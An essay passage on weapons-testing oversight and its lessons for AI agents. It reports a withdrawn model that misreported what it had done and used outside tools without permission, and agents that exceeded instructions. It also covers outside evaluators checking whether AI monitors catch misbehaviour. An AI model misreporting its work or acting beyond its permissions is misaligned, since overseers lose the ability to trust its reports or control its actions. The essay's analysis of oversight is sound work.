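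Delay costs the insurer money too. Its invoice agent would save $90,000 a month if it made mistakes on 1% of invoices, as a clerk does, so a three-month test of an agent that accurate would cost $270,000 in lost savings. If the agent's error rate were 5%, it would cost $70,000 a month more than the clerks.

Suppose that without a test the insurer would take a year to notice the bad agent, and so would lose $840,000. The test is worth its delay if the chance $p$ that the agent is bad satisfies

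$$840{,}000\,p > 270{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad p > 24\%.$$

If the insurer noticed the errors within three months, the loss would be only $210,000, and $p$ would have to exceed 56% to justify the test. Skipping the test can therefore be reasonable when errors cost little and are noticed quickly. The calculation does not support skipping it when an error could ruin a customer or go unnoticed for years.

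### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office went from 126 authorized civilian posts (106 filled) to 30.

In his memo, Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that affected how quickly the department could get the best systems to troops. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, quoted by Military Times, he argued more broadly for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

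The serious argument behind that sentence is that troops who wait for a better weapon keep using the old one, which may be more dangerous than a new one with some faults. That is a reason to field imperfect weapons, which officials could already do. Cutting the test office means they know less about a weapon's faults when they decide whether to field it.

The number of programs the office oversaw stayed between 237 and 266 from fiscal years 2021 to 2024. It then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year, according to GAO. Some programs had finished testing, others had been canceled or merged, and the office decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. The drop of 92 therefore overstates the number of weapons that lost oversight they needed.

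Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, but unevenly. The cyber group had nine of its ten posts back, while the land warfare group had five of its 19. There are now nearly four programs for each authorized civilian post, up from about two before the cuts, even though the list of programs is shorter.

GAO reported on the effects in June 2026. The staff who assess individual weapons, called action officers, told GAO they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made it more likely that troops would get weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped work on the contract with the research institute that manages the data.

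GAO found evidence of risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed. That is only mildly reassuring, because an undocumented fault is hard for an auditor to find and weapons tested in 2025 may not see combat for years.

The gap is widest for programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and weapons that the services can field quickly. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. As of February 2026, it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs, Military Times reports. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendations, but suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programs.

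The cuts also lowered the office's standing by removing its senior executive deputies, whose rank was roughly that of a two-star general. A mid-level civil servant may find it harder than they would to tell an admiral that a test plan is inadequate.

In August 2026, members of the House and Senate armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They wrote in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts, and that by the end of July the testing office's website no longer carried its unclassified annual reports. The members oppose the reorganization, but their staffing figures come from GAO. The law requires the testing office to give Congress an unclassified version of its report, but the members cite the intent of Congress to argue that the public should be able to read it too.

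The Director remained legally independent throughout, but the law had not set the size of the staff, so the Secretary could cut it by three-quarters with a memo. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job.

An insurer could weaken its own testers the same way. A promise not to interfere with their results protects them much less if the claims director sets the testing budget.

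### Faster AI, fewer required tests

The Pentagon's instructions for testing AI already leave out the generative models behind agents. In January 2026, a new AI strategy made it easier to set aside other test requirements too. The strategy memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among possible blockers to remove (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's new name for the Department of Defense.

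A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a law. Congress requires an operational test for major weapons programs, so the board can't waive that test. It can presumably waive testing requirements that appear only in the department's own manuals. Those are probably the only testing requirements for many AI tools, because the department buys these tools as software services, not major weapons.

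The strategy also calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Its stated reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that the department would now treat barriers such as test and evaluation as operational risks, as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

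The memo calls for the department to put AI in front of users, collect their comments within days and update the software quickly. It does not call for an end to testing. For an assistant that drafts emails, this approach is probably better than a long test of a model that will be out of date when the test ends.

But the same strategy covers a project to develop agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Comments from users are a poor substitute there for a test with known answers. A user can spot a clumsy sentence in an email, but an officer who gets a list of targets from an agent may have no quick way to tell that one of them is wrong, and can't reverse a strike afterwards.

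The memo also says the department should base its funding of AI tools mainly on their usage and their effect on missions. Usage is much easier to count, so it may dominate those decisions. An agent that thousands of people use every day could still be wrong too often.

Thirty days might be enough for a model update if the testers had prepared everything beforehand and the new model did only low-risk work until longer tests were done. The strategy sets the 30-day deadline but does not require either condition.

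### What AI developers require before release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework for dealing with the most serious risks from their models. These frameworks mainly use dangerous-capability thresholds.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that it considers sufficient before release. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, Google must make a case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model widely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has capability thresholds, but now relies heavily on risk reports, in which the company presents its evidence that the risks are low.

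A developer can still release a model that reaches such a threshold. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development to test additional safeguards, strengthened its controls and released it in September.

None of the three frameworks seems to set a numerical threshold for reliability, such as a minimum share of tasks that an agent must complete correctly. This is partly understandable, because a developer sells the same model to insurers, hospitals and game studios, and no single figure would suit them all. The Army, by contrast, can write a requirement for a scout helicopter because it knows how it will use the aircraft.

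A developer could still set limits on behavior that matters in almost every job, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions or misreports what it did. OpenAI came close to this in its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. The model wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

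The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Greater persistence may have been part of the trouble, because an agent that keeps trying after hitting an obstacle will sometimes try things it shouldn't. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions.

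This is good evidence that a developer's own pre-release check can stop a release without an outside veto. The Navy executive in charge of the AIM-9X missile likewise withdrew it from its test without needing an outsider to veto it.

This is only one case, and the circumstances made it easier to say no. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month, so customers already had a recent model, and the company was under public pressure over its agents' behavior. A developer with an old product and a rival about to overtake it would find the decision much harder.

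Outsiders also can't tell how strict the gate was. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the news accounts don't report the bar or the model's score. Comparing a new model with the last one is sensible, but a company can still sell one unreliable model after another if each only has to match its predecessor. The insurer should ask for the rates and the number of trials behind them.

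### Outsiders inside the companies

Both companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices in late 2026. The arrangements differ a good deal.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had begun to receive access much like an employee's, including company laptops, desks and internal tools. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can insist on removing information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

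OpenAI signed up four organizations for the first round of assessments, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are assessing whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect it. Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

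The table compares two of these arrangements with the test office.

| | Test office | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Approves the test plan and sets the number of test articles | Similar to an employee's | Selected models and tests for six weeks |
| Money | Congress funds it | Anthropic's criteria rule out equity in the company | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
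| Publication | Same report to the Secretary and Congress, with an unclassified version | Its own report, with narrow redactions | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to stop a release | None, but full production must wait for its report | None in the published terms | None, but it can take concerns to a board committee |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, only OpenAI and its board committee would learn the details. A company has fair reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but it could allow publication once the model is on sale.

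Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The restriction on employees' accounts protects OpenAI from office gossip, but a worried employee's account may be the only early evidence of a problem.

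OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

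Anthropic's arrangement also has critics. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR itself has disclosed the social ties and that it shares a building with some AI company staff.

I think the complaint about authority is the most important. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The complaint about staff is weaker now, because Anthropic announced the team of six a month after Gyges wrote. The Pentagon's test office is also small, with fewer than 50 civilian posts for 173 weapons programs.

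Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years. Accenture makes money helping other companies adopt AI, so it has some reason not to upset Anthropic, a leading supplier.

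### Reviews that arrive after the release

METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome conclusions. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from that version.

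Anthropic's report concluded that the risk was low. METR's review added that safeguards were not the main reason the risk was low, which matters because capabilities are rising quickly.

But the October review assessed the situation as of July, so no release depended on it. The same was true in May, when METR (2026) published its review of a February risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. METR expected Anthropic to revise that report after the review, so the review had some effect, but it could not affect the decision to release the model.

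METR's wider study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, looked at agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. It wasn't tied to a release either.

The test office's legal position is stronger here, because full production has to wait for its report. Officials can ignore the report, but they can't claim it came too late. AI developers could copy that rule without giving anyone a veto. They would agree not to release a major model until an outside evaluator had published a report on it, favorable or not. This might delay a release by a few weeks, or longer if the developer didn't bring the evaluator in early.

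Early access can also help evaluators catch problems that arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A missile is stored until someone loads it onto an aircraft, but a developer's staff may use a new model for months before any customer does. A pass/fail test at release can't prevent harm during those months, so a developer also needs one before the model starts work inside the company.

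### Dividing the jobs at the insurer

The insurer needs to keep the person who runs the test separate from the person who gains from the launch, but it doesn't need a test office with its own statute to do that. Its internal auditors could run the test with a budget from the board and adjusters borrowed from an office that won't use the agent. The supplier can answer the auditors' questions and correct factual errors, but shouldn't edit the report.

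The claims director can still make the decision, because the director has to run the department afterwards. The auditors should send their full report to the board and the director at the same time, and the agent shouldn't start work until both have it.

If the agent fails, the director might send it back for repairs, restrict it to the claims it handles well or cancel the contract. If the director has a good reason to launch it anyway, such as a storm that has left thousands of customers waiting, the director should write down the reason, the limits on what the agent may pay and the date the permission ends. On that date, the insurer goes back to its clerks unless the agent has passed a new test.
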